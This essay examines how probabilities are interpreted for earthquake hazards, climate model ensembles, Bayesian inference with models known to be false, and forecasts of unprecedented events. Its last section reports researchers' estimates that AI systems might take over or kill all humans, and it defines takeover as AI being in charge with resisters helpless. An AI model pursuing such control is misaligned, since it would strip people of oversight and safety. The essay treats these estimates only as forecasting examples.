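The region has had no earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more since Loma Prieta in 1989, before the forecast period began. The largest since then, according to USGS's *M6.0 South Napa, California Earthquake*, had a magnitude of 6.0 and significantly damaged more than 100 structures in August 2014. It fits the 1999 report, which gave a probability of at least 0.80 to an earthquake between magnitude 6.0 and 6.7 before 2030.

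If we spread the 0.70 evenly over the 30 years with a Poisson model, the probability of no major earthquake in the first 27 was 0.3 to the power 0.9, or about 34%, so the quiet is not very surprising. The same model gives a probability of about 11% for one in the remaining three years. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether 0.70 was a good estimate in 1999.

### Turning a rate into a probability

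Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) is the usual method for turning earthquake records into probabilities of shaking. Many countries rely on it to write building codes and choose sites for nuclear power plants. Stark objects that its probabilities come from its assumptions, and he uses the example of magnitude 8 earthquakes to show where those assumptions enter.

1. Records show that earthquakes of magnitude 8 happen about once a century in some region. This is only a count, with no randomness in it.
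2. The analyst says that there is a 1% chance of one next year. This adds the assumption that chance decides when earthquakes happen. A region where one struck in the first year of every century would have the same rate.
3. The analyst applies the same 1% to every year. This adds the assumption that conditions don't change, although earthquakes cluster in space and time.
4. The analyst treats the years as independent. The probability of 50 years without such an earthquake is then 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.61, so the probability of at least one is 39%.

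Other assumptions fit the same rate. If earthquakes came exactly 100 years apart, the probability of one in the next 50 years would be 0 if the last was 20 years ago and 1 if it was 60 years ago. If they came in pairs a few months apart, with pairs occurring at random once every 200 years on average, the probability would be 22%.

The rate is also uncertain. Suppose a 200-year record contains two earthquakes. Even if the Poisson model is right, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one earthquake in 830 years to one in 28 years. The probability of an earthquake in the next 50 years could then be anywhere from 6% to 84%.

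PSHA next multiplies the rate of each kind of earthquake by the probability that it would shake a given site harder than some threshold, and adds up the results. For example, suppose a nearby fault has a large earthquake once in 200 years, and half of these exceed the threshold at the site. A distant fault has one once in 100 years, and a tenth of these exceed it. The site then exceeds the threshold at a rate of 0.005 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0035 a year. Under the Poisson assumption, the probability that the shaking exceeds the threshold at least once in 50 years is 16%.

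American codes generally require buildings to withstand shaking that has a calculated 2% probability of occurring in 50 years. Such shaking would be expected about once in 2,500 years, but the Survey's catalogue of Bay Area earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more goes back only to 1850. Geological evidence extends the record for some faults, and the rest comes from the model.

### Stark's general case

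Stark calls it "quantifauxcation" to assign a meaningless number and then treat it as meaningful because it is a number. His main test for it is what he jokingly calls the rabbit theorem, which says that nobody can pull a rabbit out of a hat unless a rabbit was put in first. Similarly, a calculation can't produce a probability unless somebody put probability into it, and the steps from the magnitude 8 record to 39% show where that happened. His point that rates are not probabilities, illustrated earlier by the 100 people of whom one will die, is a special case of this.

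He compares PSHA to a casino game in which nature turns over one card per period from an "earthquake deck", and a card with a number on it means an earthquake of that size. Seismologists argue about how many eights the deck contains and whether anybody reshuffles it. He asks why they don't compare earthquakes to terrorist bombings instead. We don't know when or where the next bombing will be, though we know some likely targets, and nobody thinks terrorists choose by drawing cards.

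Stark says the casino comparison could be apt in three ways: if the physics of earthquakes were random, if random models described the records well, or if they predicted future earthquakes. He denies all three. As evidence, he notes that three of the most destructive recent earthquakes, in China in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and Japan in 2011, struck regions that hazard maps showed as relatively safe. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the world's many low-probability places will be hit even if the maps are right. Earthquakes are also likely to be most destructive where people didn't expect them and so didn't build to withstand them. A fair test would check the maps against what happened in all the places they cover, including those where no disaster occurred.

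Computer simulation is another way to get a probability from the modeller's own assumptions. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws random values for the unknown quantities many times and counts the results. Suppose a modeller knows only that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, is between 2°C and 5°C. If the computer draws values evenly from that range, about a third of the runs will have a sensitivity above 4°C.

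But the modeller could equally well start from the extra heat that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming. Doubling carbon dioxide traps roughly 4 watts per square metre, so a sensitivity of 2°C means that the Earth sheds an extra 2 watts per square metre for each degree, and a sensitivity of 5°C means 0.8 watts. If the computer draws this value evenly between 0.8 and 2, only a sixth of the runs will have a sensitivity above 4°C. This is the wine-water paradox again. More runs would make each fraction more precise but would not help anyone choose between them.

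Stark also objects to merging ignorance with randomness. When a calculation uses probabilities for both geologists' opinions about faults and measurements of those faults, he says, it treats the brain as an unbiased instrument of known accuracy. But people are overconfident, and they are bad at judging even the weight of an object in their hand. Geologists also form their opinions from the same earthquakes they later use as data, so the calculation may count the same evidence twice.

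He borrows a related example from Le Cam. Someone's distribution for a coin's bias might be based on a hunch, 5 tosses or 200 tosses, and you can't tell which from the distribution alone. A Bayesian can answer that two people with the same distribution should make the same bets, however they arrived at it. But someone else deciding whether to trust the distribution will want to know if there were any tosses.

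These are serious complaints, but they don't all show that earthquake probabilities are category mistakes. The claim that the Bay Area's 0.70 is a frequency does presuppose something false. But the number makes sense as a degree of belief, and most of Stark's criticism of it in that sense is that it has too little support, which evidence could fix.

### The spread of a set of climate models

Several dozen research groups run climate models, which are programs that calculate how the air, oceans and ice respond to greenhouse gases. Stark calls a confidence interval "cargo cult" if it comes from treating the spread of these models' results as a probability distribution for the real climate, because it copies the arithmetic of a real confidence interval without the random sampling or random errors that justify the arithmetic.

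Climate models are not a random sample. Suppose ten models have an average warming of 3.7°C and a standard deviation of 0.7°C. If the group whose model gives exactly 3.7°C submits ten more copies of it, the standard deviation falls to 0.5°C, though nobody has learned anything about the climate. Real groups share ideas and computer code. If all the models leave out the same process, averaging them doesn't remove the resulting error.

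Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith named this problem in *Escape from Model-Land* (2019). Model-land is an imaginary world in which the models are perfect, and a probability calculated by counting model runs is a probability in that world. The paper describes two ways to relate model results to the real world. One is to compare a model's forecasts repeatedly with new observations. The other is to use expert judgement about how closely the model resembles the world, when such comparison is impossible.

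*A successful prediction of the record CO2 rise* illustrates the first solution. The forecasters published a range each year for the atmospheric concentration of CO2. If the method is good, the observed value should fall outside the range in a little over 4% of years, which gives a 21% probability of at least one miss in 5 years and 37% in 10. So one or two misses wouldn't discredit the forecasters, but many would. Forecasts of warming by the end of the century can't be checked this way, because that warming will happen only once.

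The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, took the second approach in 2013. In its highest-emission scenario, the models' average warming by the last two decades of the 21st century was 3.7°C, and a bell curve fitted to their results had 90% of its probability between 2.6°C and 4.8°C. The IPCC called this range "likely", a term with a fixed meaning in its reports, rather than 90% probable.

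| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability that warming would fall outside the range could therefore be as high as a third, rather than the tenth that the models gave. The authors added the difference to allow for possible errors in the models. Stark would say that they had no way to measure that allowance, and no calculation does lead from the models to 66% rather than 50% or 80%. But reporting 90% would have been worse, because the authors knew it was too confident. Terms such as "likely" also cover ranges, so an author can use them without claiming to know whether the probability is 70% or 85%.

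For its 2021 report, the IPCC combined models with observed warming and other evidence about climate sensitivity to produce its ranges for global warming, instead of taking them straight from the spread of models as it had before. It did so because some newer models warmed faster than the historical record supported. Stark's objection to counting models as if they were random draws applies much less to these ranges, although they still depend on expert judgement.

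### How one could test a hazard model

The seismologists Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan give the best reply to Stark on earthquakes in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2017). They agree that neither a purely frequentist nor a purely subjectivist reading of hazard estimates is adequate. They propose specifying exactly which observations a probability is about, and call this an experimental concept.

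*A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting* (Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan, 2021) uses volcanic ash to illustrate the distinction between randomness and ignorance. The data are yearly records of whether the ash load at a site exceeded a threshold. If experts judge the years to be exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem lets them treat the record as having a definite but unknown long-run frequency. Randomness is then the year-to-year variation at that frequency, and ignorance is not knowing the frequency. The weighted estimates from different models form a distribution that is supposed to show where the frequency lies.

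This lets "± 0.1" mean the spread of estimates of a frequency. It also answers Stark's complaint that the physics of earthquakes isn't random, because it attributes randomness only to the chosen sequence of observations.

It also allows the whole set of models to fail. Marzocchi and colleagues call this an ontological error, meaning that the true frequency doesn't look like a draw from the experts' distribution. Suppose the models agree that strong shaking has a yearly probability between 0.5% and 2% at each of 50 sites. Over 40 years there are 2,000 site-years, so the models predict between 10 and 40 cases. A count of 75 would be far too high to explain by chance, and would be strong evidence against every model in the set. With a single site, the models predict less than one case in 40 years, so no likely result could refute them.

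Using many sites in place of many years works only if the sites are independent, and one large earthquake can shake dozens of them at once. For volcanoes, Marzocchi and colleagues write that they know of no case where the data are good enough for the full test. Someone also has to judge that the years or sites are exchangeable, which is the reference class problem in another form. So this reply shows how hazard probabilities could be tested, but not that anyone has tested the ones in use.

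A distribution from a single model can be badly overconfident. For one site near Campi Flegrei, a volcano beside Naples, five versions of a model gave inconsistent distributions for the probability of heavy ash, and Marzocchi and colleagues replaced them with a wider one. Even a wide mixture of models may be too narrow. Zaccagnino and Sornette (2026) object in *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that weighting alternative models assumes the models together represent the physics of faults adequately, when all of them are highly simplified.

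Seismologists have tested some forecasts by making them before the events. In 1985 USGS scientists forecast, with 95% confidence, that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault, before 1993. Earlier earthquakes of that size had struck there about every 22 years. The next one came in 2004.

The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test was larger. Before 2006, researchers submitted forecasts for 7,682 small cells in and around California, and over the next five years 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more struck the area. The most successful forecast used the locations of earlier, smaller earthquakes, so records of past earthquakes help predict where future ones will occur. But about half of the 31 were connected with a single magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico, which is hard to reconcile with the Poisson assumption that earthquakes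 occur independently. The five-year test also gave almost no information about earthquakes as large as the one in the Bay Area forecast.

Researchers mostly have to test models of large earthquakes on past events. *Earthquake forecasting from paleoseismic records* uses geological traces of old earthquakes on 93 fault segments. The researchers removed the latest earthquake from each record and used their models to date it from the others. The 95% intervals from a weighted average of models contained the date for only 79 segments (85%), so those forecasts were overconfident. The Poisson model's intervals contained the date for 89 segments (96%) but were twice as wide on average. The overconfidence is a reason for caution about the rise in the Bay Area's earthquake probability to 74%, which depends on models where the time since the last earthquake matters.

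### Why building codes want a number

In *Experimental Concepts for Testing Seismic Hazard Models*, Marzocchi and Jordan (2015) call hazard analysis the main way useful information about earthquakes reaches society, and conclude that seismologists must use probability. Stark thinks people could do without it. Instead of asking how to give a building a 90% chance of lasting 100 years, he would ask how best to spend, say, $10 million on strengthening it. This question is easier to answer because engineers understand buildings much better than anyone understands faults.

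His suggestion works well for the owner of one building with a fixed budget. It is less useful to people writing a national building code, who have to decide how much owners in each city must spend. They can't work out how much stronger San Francisco's buildings should be than Chicago's just by ranking San Francisco higher. They could avoid probabilities by designing for the worst earthquake that geologists consider plausible in each place, but large earthquakes are plausible in many places where they are very rare. Owners would then have to spend as much on preparing for an earthquake that happens every 50,000 years as for one that happens every 200.

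Needing a number doesn't make any particular number right. People who write building codes need the relative hazard of different places more than the exact figure of 2% in 50 years. The relative hazard is also easier to check, since the California test showed that some maps of future earthquakes are better than others. Engineers can see that the models disagree about a site only if seismologists publish the spread of the estimates as well as the average. The engineers could then design for the stronger shaking near the top of the range.

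## Probabilities for models known to be false

Everyone who builds an earthquake or climate model knows that it simplifies the Earth. George Box wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong, and statisticians often repeat a later version of the remark, that all models are wrong but some are useful. This is awkward for Bayesians, who usually interpret the probability of a model as the probability that it is true.

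Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, illustrates the problem with tropical storms. Meteorologists want to predict a storm's highest wind speed from its lowest air pressure, and one formula for this is

wind speed = α × (1010 − pressure)ⁿ + error

The parameters α and n have to be inferred from past storms. If α is 12 and n is 0.5, a storm with a pressure of 910 millibars should have winds of about 12 × √100 = 120 knots. The formula depends on simplifying assumptions that no real storm meets, so meteorologists know before they look at any data that no values of α and n make it exactly right. If a probability distribution over α and n is read as the probability that each pair of values is exactly right, it contradicts this knowledge, because it implies that some pair is certain to be right.

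1. On the usual Bayesian reading, the probability of a hypothesis is how confident one should be that it is true.
2. The rules of probability give 1 to anything that a person's background knowledge implies.
3. Meteorologists' background knowledge implies that every version of the formula is false.
4. So the denial of each version has probability 1, and each version has probability 0.
5. Yet Bayesians give the versions positive probabilities. They have to, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and can never raise a zero.

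Vassend calls this the interpretive problem. If a model is known to be false, even a whole range of values, such as n from 0.4 to 0.6, should have probability zero. In a smooth distribution, the exact value n = 0.5 has probability zero, but that range might have 70%.

Models known to be false are common. Linguists who reconstruct family trees of languages assume, falsely, that a language splits in an instant and that its branches never influence each other again. Sprenger notes that the standard hypothesis in a drug trial, that the drug has no effect at all, is also nearly always false, if only by a tiny amount. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that physicists agree that even general relativity and the standard model of particle physics are both ultimately wrong, partly because they contradict each other.

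By Malik's criterion, "this formula has a probability of 70%" is false but not a category mistake, since the formula does have a probability, namely 0. Some statisticians hold that models, like maps, are neither true nor false. On that view, the claim is a category mistake if "probability" means the probability of being true.

### Repairs that fail

To repair this, a Bayesian could add "none of these" to the list of hypotheses. But because she knows every formula on the list is false, she would have to give "none of these" all the probability, and Sprenger points out that she could then no longer distinguish a good formula from a bad one. She also couldn't update that probability properly, because "none of these" doesn't specify how probable any particular wind speed is.

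Another option is to assign the probability to "this model is the best one", which can be true of a false model. Suppose one model of a coin has it landing heads 40% of the time and the other 80%. Under the 40% model, the next toss has a 40% probability of heads, whatever came before. "The 40% model is the better of the two" doesn't imply any particular probability of heads, since the real figure might be 10% or 50%. Someone who finds those two figures equally likely should give heads a probability of 30% on the first toss and 24% after a tail, because a tail makes the 10% figure more likely. She needs a probability for each possible real figure to make these predictions, and a scientist who had those wouldn't need the false models.

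Bayes' theorem needs a prior and a likelihood for the same hypothesis. The statistician Stephen Walker proposed in 2013 that the prior should give the probability that each parameter value is the one closest to the real process. Vassend objects that the likelihood is still for the hypothesis that the value is correct, so the theorem can't combine the two. He adds that Walker was aware of the difficulty. *A Bayesian framework for multilevel data under model mis-specification* (2026) accepts that Walker's "best guess" value has a clear meaning, but argues that Bayes' theorem may be the wrong way to learn about parameters when a model is deliberately false.

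Giving odds instead of probabilities doesn't help. Some psychologists have suggested it because a person who says "5 to 1 for model A over model B" needn't claim that either is true. But *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that odds carry the same information as probabilities, and between two models, odds of 5 to 1 are the same as probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6. If neither model can be true, it is as hard to see what the odds refer to as what the probabilities refer to.

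The Bayes factor is still meaningful when both models are false. It is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other, so it compares the models' predictions. Problems arise when someone multiplies it by prior odds and reads the result as confidence in the models.

### Closest to the truth, or true on a supposition

Vassend solves this by reinterpreting the probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is closer to the truth than the other hypotheses under consideration. The rules change to match, so a group of hypotheses gets probability 1 if one of them must be the closest, even if they are all false. Vassend insists that the probability still belongs to the hypothesis itself, which makes predictions, and not to the statement that the hypothesis is closest.

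"Closest" requires a way of measuring closeness. Suppose meteorologists consider only straight lines for the relationship between wind speed and pressure, although they know the real relationship is a curve and wind speed changes fairly slowly with pressure. An engineer designing a building to withstand storms wants the line whose largest error is as small as possible. By that measure some steep lines can't be the closest, so they get probability 0. If closeness is instead measured by a line's smallest error, any line that crosses the curve has a smallest error of zero, and steep lines should get more probability because they are more likely to cross it.

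Few people would use that second measure, but realistic measures can also disagree. An insurer who cares about the average error may prefer a different line from the engineer's. Vassend concludes that the rational probability of a false model depends partly on what someone wants to use the model for. Bayesians usually deny that probabilities depend on people's goals, which they represent separately as the values people place on outcomes.

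Sprenger keeps the ordinary meaning of probability but makes every probability, including priors and posteriors, conditional on a supposition, as he did for the fair die. A 70% probability for some range of n is how confident one would be that n lies in that range if one supposed that some version of the storm formula was exactly right. One can suppose this while knowing it is false, and nobody has to bet on the formula at those odds. Two people who make the same supposition can still have different priors.

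Vassend argues that the two readings are equivalent. On a simplified version of David Lewis's account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible world most like ours in which A holds. Supposing that one of the formulas is true then means considering the most similar world in which one of them is, and the formula that holds there is the one closest to the truth in our world.

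### Two wrong models of a coin

Suppose someone knows that a coin's real frequency of heads is neither 40% nor 80%, but still uses two models with those frequencies and gives each model a prior probability of 50%. She tosses the coin twice and gets two heads, which have a probability of 0.16 on the 40% model and 0.64 on the 80% model. Bayes' theorem gives the 80% model a posterior probability of 0.64/(0.16 + 0.64), which is 80%.

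On Sprenger's reading, this is how confident she would be in the 80% model if she supposed that one of the two was right. On Vassend's, it is the probability that the real frequency is nearer to 80% than to 40%, which means above 60% if closeness is simple distance. If she thinks all frequencies equally likely beforehand, the probability that the real one is above 60% starts at 40%, and two heads raise it to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, so the posterior of 80% is nearly right on Vassend's reading.

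Suppose a coin lands heads 610 times in 1,000 tosses, and two models that put the chance of heads at 40% and 80% start with even odds. Each head doubles the odds on the 80% model and each tail divides them by three, so the odds end at about 280 to 1 for the 40% model. These odds are badly wrong if read as odds on which model is closer to the truth, because the real frequency is probably a little above 60%, which is closer to 80% than to 40%.

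| Probability for the 80% model | Bayes' theorem with the two models | Nearer in simple distance | Nearer by logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 50% | 40% | 39% |
| After 2 heads in 2 tosses | 80% | 78% | 77% |
| After 610 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.4% | 74% | 42% |

Part of the gap comes from the measure of closeness. Bayes' theorem in effect applies a logarithmic score, by which the 40% model is closer whenever the real frequency is below 61.3%. But even by that measure, the 80% model has a 42% probability of being the closer one, compared with 0.4% under Bayes' theorem. The theorem makes the tosses almost decisive because neither model allows for a frequency in between.

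On Vassend's reading, then, updating in the usual way can give the wrong answer. Vassend anticipated this, and he ends by saying that the new readings may sometimes justify a different measure of evidence and a different updating rule, though he leaves the argument for another occasion.

On Sprenger's reading, 0.4% is correct. If the frequency had to be 40% or 80%, 610 heads would be very unlikely either way, but slightly less so for 40%. The readings are therefore equivalent only if one supposes in Lewis's way. Dethier illustrated the difference with Oswald. Given the 610 heads, one can conclude that if either model is right, it is the 40% one, just as one can conclude that if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did. Which model would hold in the world most like ours is a separate question.

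### Niiniluoto's correction

Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, calls Vassend's intuition about the two readings "basically correct" but says the technical details need elaboration and correction. He refers to his book *Truthlikeness* (1987) for the right tools. One of them is expected closeness, which he also uses in *Approaching probabilistic laws* (2021). It is the average of how close a model would be to the truth in each possible case, weighted by the probability of each case.

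Choosing the model with the smallest expected error can favour one that has no chance of being the closest. Suppose a coin's real frequency of heads is either 20% or 80%, with equal probability, and the candidate models are 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% model is never the closest, but it is always off by 30 points. Each of the others is equally likely to be off by 10 points or 70, an average of 40. Somebody who has to rely on one model may well prefer the 50% one.

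Niiniluoto observes that expected closeness can be high for a hypothesis whose probability is zero, so it also avoids the contradiction about known falsehoods. For the 1,000 tosses, the expected logarithmic distance from the truth is about 0.090 for the 40% model and 0.096 for the 80% model, where 0 is a perfect match. It is much more sensible to report that the two models are almost equally bad than to give one of them a probability of 99.6%.

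The drawback is that the average needs a probability for each possible truth. The possible truths are easy to list for a coin, but a meteorologist can't list every way in which wind speed might depend on pressure.

### Acting on the number

Neither reinterpretation explains why anyone should act on the resulting probabilities. After the 1,000 tosses, averaging the two models by their posteriors gives the next toss a 40% probability of heads. Someone who trusted this would charge about 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and lose an average of 21 cents on each. The 40% would be right if one of the models were true, but that does not reduce her losses.

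Sprenger accepts that a model's predictions need correcting before anyone relies on them. An engineer who calculates a cannonball's path from gravity alone knows that air resistance matters, and adjusts the answer from experience. Sprenger says Bayesian models are no worse off than other models here, and leaves open how the adjustment should work. That seems fair, but it means that how confident to be often depends on judgement about the model rather than on the posterior.

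Vassend's reading has a different gap. An engineer calculating the expected damage to a building needs to know what winds to expect if a given formula is the closest. The closest formula might be off by 5 knots or by 50, so she can't decide how strong to make the walls from a 60% probability that a formula is the closest.

Someone who only wants good predictions can choose the weights for that purpose. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that when every model is wrong, a method called stacking can predict better than weights based on the models' probabilities. Stacking chooses the weights whose mixture best predicts data that the models haven't seen. For the coin it would give 52.5% to the 80% model and 47.5% to the 40% model, because that mixture predicts heads 61% of the time. The 52.5% is not a degree of belief in the 80% model, since it is chosen only to make the mixture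 predict well.

### What the posterior does when the model is wrong

Many statisticians now justify Bayesian updating without assuming that the model is true. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews this work, which treats the posterior as the distribution over the hypotheses that minimises the sum of two penalties, one for predicting the data badly and one for moving away from the prior.

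For the coin that landed heads twice, staying at 50% for each model gives a penalty of 1.14 for poor predictions and none for moving away from 50%. Putting everything on the 80% model gives a penalty of 0.45 for predictions and 0.69 for moving, for the same total. The posterior, which puts 80% on that model, has a total penalty of 0.92, the lowest of any division. The calculation doesn't require either model to be true, but it also doesn't make the posterior a probability of truth. It justifies the posterior only for someone who agrees that these are the right penalties.

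Given enough data, the posterior settles on the parameter value whose predictions have the best logarithmic score. Jewson stresses that more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally don't correct a wrong model. The posterior also doesn't show that the model is wrong. *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data* (2025) points out that the posterior's large-sample formula is the same whether or not the model is correct.

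The posterior's width can be wrong as well as its centre. A Bayesian who assumed that Berk and Freedman's 100 probation cases were independent would be overconfident, reporting a range based on a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points instead of the correct 5.8.

One remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which makes the data count for less. A power of 0.43 would widen this Bayesian's range to the right size by treating her 100 cases as if they were 43. In a model with several parameters, a single power usually can't correct the ranges for all of them. Many methods for choosing the power aim for ranges that cover the target value at the stated rate over repeated samples, so Bayesians who use these methods are using Neyman's standard to decide how confident to be.

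Other statisticians replace the logarithmic score. Its penalties have no upper limit, so one mistyped wind speed can shift the estimate a long way. Scores that limit the penalty are less sensitive to such errors. When the model is wrong, however, different scores lead to different "best" parameter values, even with the same model and data. This supports Vassend's claim that the best false hypothesis depends on what it is for.

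### Models to check, not to believe

Gelman and Shalizi prefer not to give models probabilities of being true. They write that most statisticians don't believe their models, so their prior degree of belief in the whole set of hypotheses "is not 1 but 0". They regard the prior as an assumption that keeps estimates from reacting too strongly to small amounts of data. Like any other assumption, it can be bad, and the way to find out is to test the model.

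Gelman and Shalizi's main test is to simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. As in Dawid's test of a fair coin, a count far outside the expected range discredits the model, and the 40% model would almost never produce 610 heads in 1,000 tosses. The 99.6% posterior doesn't show this failure, because it compares the 40% model only with another that fails just as badly. Gelman and Shalizi would then build a larger model that contains both, such as one that allows any frequency of heads, which would estimate the frequency at about 61%.

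They used this approach to study how income affects voting in American states. Their first model assumed that the gap between rich and poor voters was the same in every state. Graphs showed that this didn't fit the survey data, so they let the gap vary and found that it was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The improved model failed for the 2008 election, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

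They also distrust such probabilities for a technical reason. Suppose a laboratory's average reading is 54, with a standard error of 2, and it compares the hypothesis that the true value is exactly 50 with a model that allows any value in some wide range. If the two start with equal probabilities and the range is 100 units wide, the hypothesis of exactly 50 has a posterior probability of about 73%. If the range is 1,000 units wide, that rises to 96%. Yet the wide model's estimate of the true value is 54, give or take 4, in both cases. The arbitrary choice of range makes no difference to the estimate but changes the odds between the models tenfold.

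Gelman and Shalizi accept that model probabilities can be useful for prediction if nobody takes them too seriously. Their advice suits researchers who can keep collecting data and improving their models. It helps less when someone must decide now between two models that have passed every test but make different predictions, because she still has to weight them somehow. They also admit that a model broad enough to include every possibility would be unworkable, so researchers have to stop expanding their model while it is still false.

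The interpretive problem also applies to probabilities within the model. The statisticians in the voting study use posteriors for quantities such as the gap in Mississippi, although they give no credence to the model that produces them. Gelman and Shalizi answer that the model only has to resemble the real process closely enough, in the respects that matter, for conclusions drawn from it to be reliable. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that this philosophy is underdeveloped. For the Mississippi gap, at least, a new survey can show whether the estimate was accurate.

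## Unprecedented events and events without an agreed definition

A new survey can check an estimate about Mississippi's voters, but there are no past cases to count for an event that has never happened. The most debated example is human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed with Coxon and put the probability of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Fox Business reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* that Hubinger also said the danger didn't come from present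 models.

In November the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano then explained "high" as something like a coin flip if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. A week later he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

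Hubinger and Christiano were talking about different events. Hubinger meant the death of every human, while Christiano meant that AI systems would be in charge and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. Christiano thinks many people might die in a takeover, but his definition doesn't require it.

### Alexander's defence

In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to unprecedented events. He points out that nobody objects to saying "Humanity probably won't land on Mars before 2050". People then want to know how unlikely a landing is, since reaching Pluto and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely" but to very different degrees. He argues that a percentage answers this better than a growing list of adverbs, and that a space agency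 might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance.

Christiano's statements are a good example. "High risk" told his audience little, but a number can be checked against his other numbers. If the risk over three years is 50% and the risk in the first year is 10%, then after a quiet first year the risk over the next two must be 44%. A listener can ask why he expects the danger to grow so quickly. (The comparison is rough, because the two figures may assume different speeds of development.)

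Numbers don't remove all the ambiguity. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave AI catastrophe a probability of 15% and described herself as a techno-optimist. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who mention this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times smaller.

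Alexander also answers the complaint that giving a probability implies more knowledge than one has. He gives heads 50% both for a fair coin and for one with an unknown bias, much as a Bayesian would treat Ellsberg's two urns alike. He thinks a probability expresses only the balance between the outcomes, and people can ask separately how much evidence he has.

Alexander goes further and says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That answer depends on how the possibilities are listed, which is a familiar problem. If the list also included "something else destroys the world", AI would get only 1/3. The problem matters little here because he thinks nobody is that ignorant. People know, for example, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

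Alexander's main argument uses the example of Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests. Suppose they say that a president has a 17% chance of impeachment. Their forecasts are calibrated, and prediction markets and other good forecasters arrive at similar numbers. The number rises and falls with the news by amounts that most people find reasonable, and an oil trader who relies on it will do better in the long run than one who picks a different number. Alexander says that a number with all these properties may as well be called the chance of impeachment. If someone insists that it is something else, he offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it the same way.

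This is close to instrumentalism, and it seems right about impeachments. But Alexander then gives a 20% shmrobability to AI destroying all humans before 2100, and nobody has shown that this number has any of the four properties. It is intelligible as a credence, but whether it also works like Samotsvety's 17% depends on evidence about forecasters.

### How well people forecast one-off events

Calibration can be measured across dissimilar events. A forecaster who gives 20% to an election result, a treaty and a stock market crash can pool them with all her other 20% forecasts and count how many came true. Alexander cites studies in which people who often use probabilities were well calibrated, and others in which the best forecasters' extra digit was informative, so that events they put at 23% happened closer to 23% of the time than 20%. He gives no figures for these studies. If the true rate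 is 23%, it takes about 2,100 independent events to have a 95% chance that the observed rate will be nearer to 23% than to 20%.

The most useful evidence on extinction comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100, and won money for persuading one another.

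The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions that had them by 2025. AI progress surprised both groups. The table gives the average probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
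|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have given the whole set a probability of about 1 in 32,000. But faster progress in AI raises all four scores together, so this is more like one large mistake than four. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million.

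Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the trend rule. So forecasters have real skill at predicting one-off events a few years ahead, though perhaps less than admirers of superforecasters would expect.

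The two groups differed much more about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 6% probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor report figures of 3% for AI specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters. The specialists also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or below and a quarter giving 12% or above.

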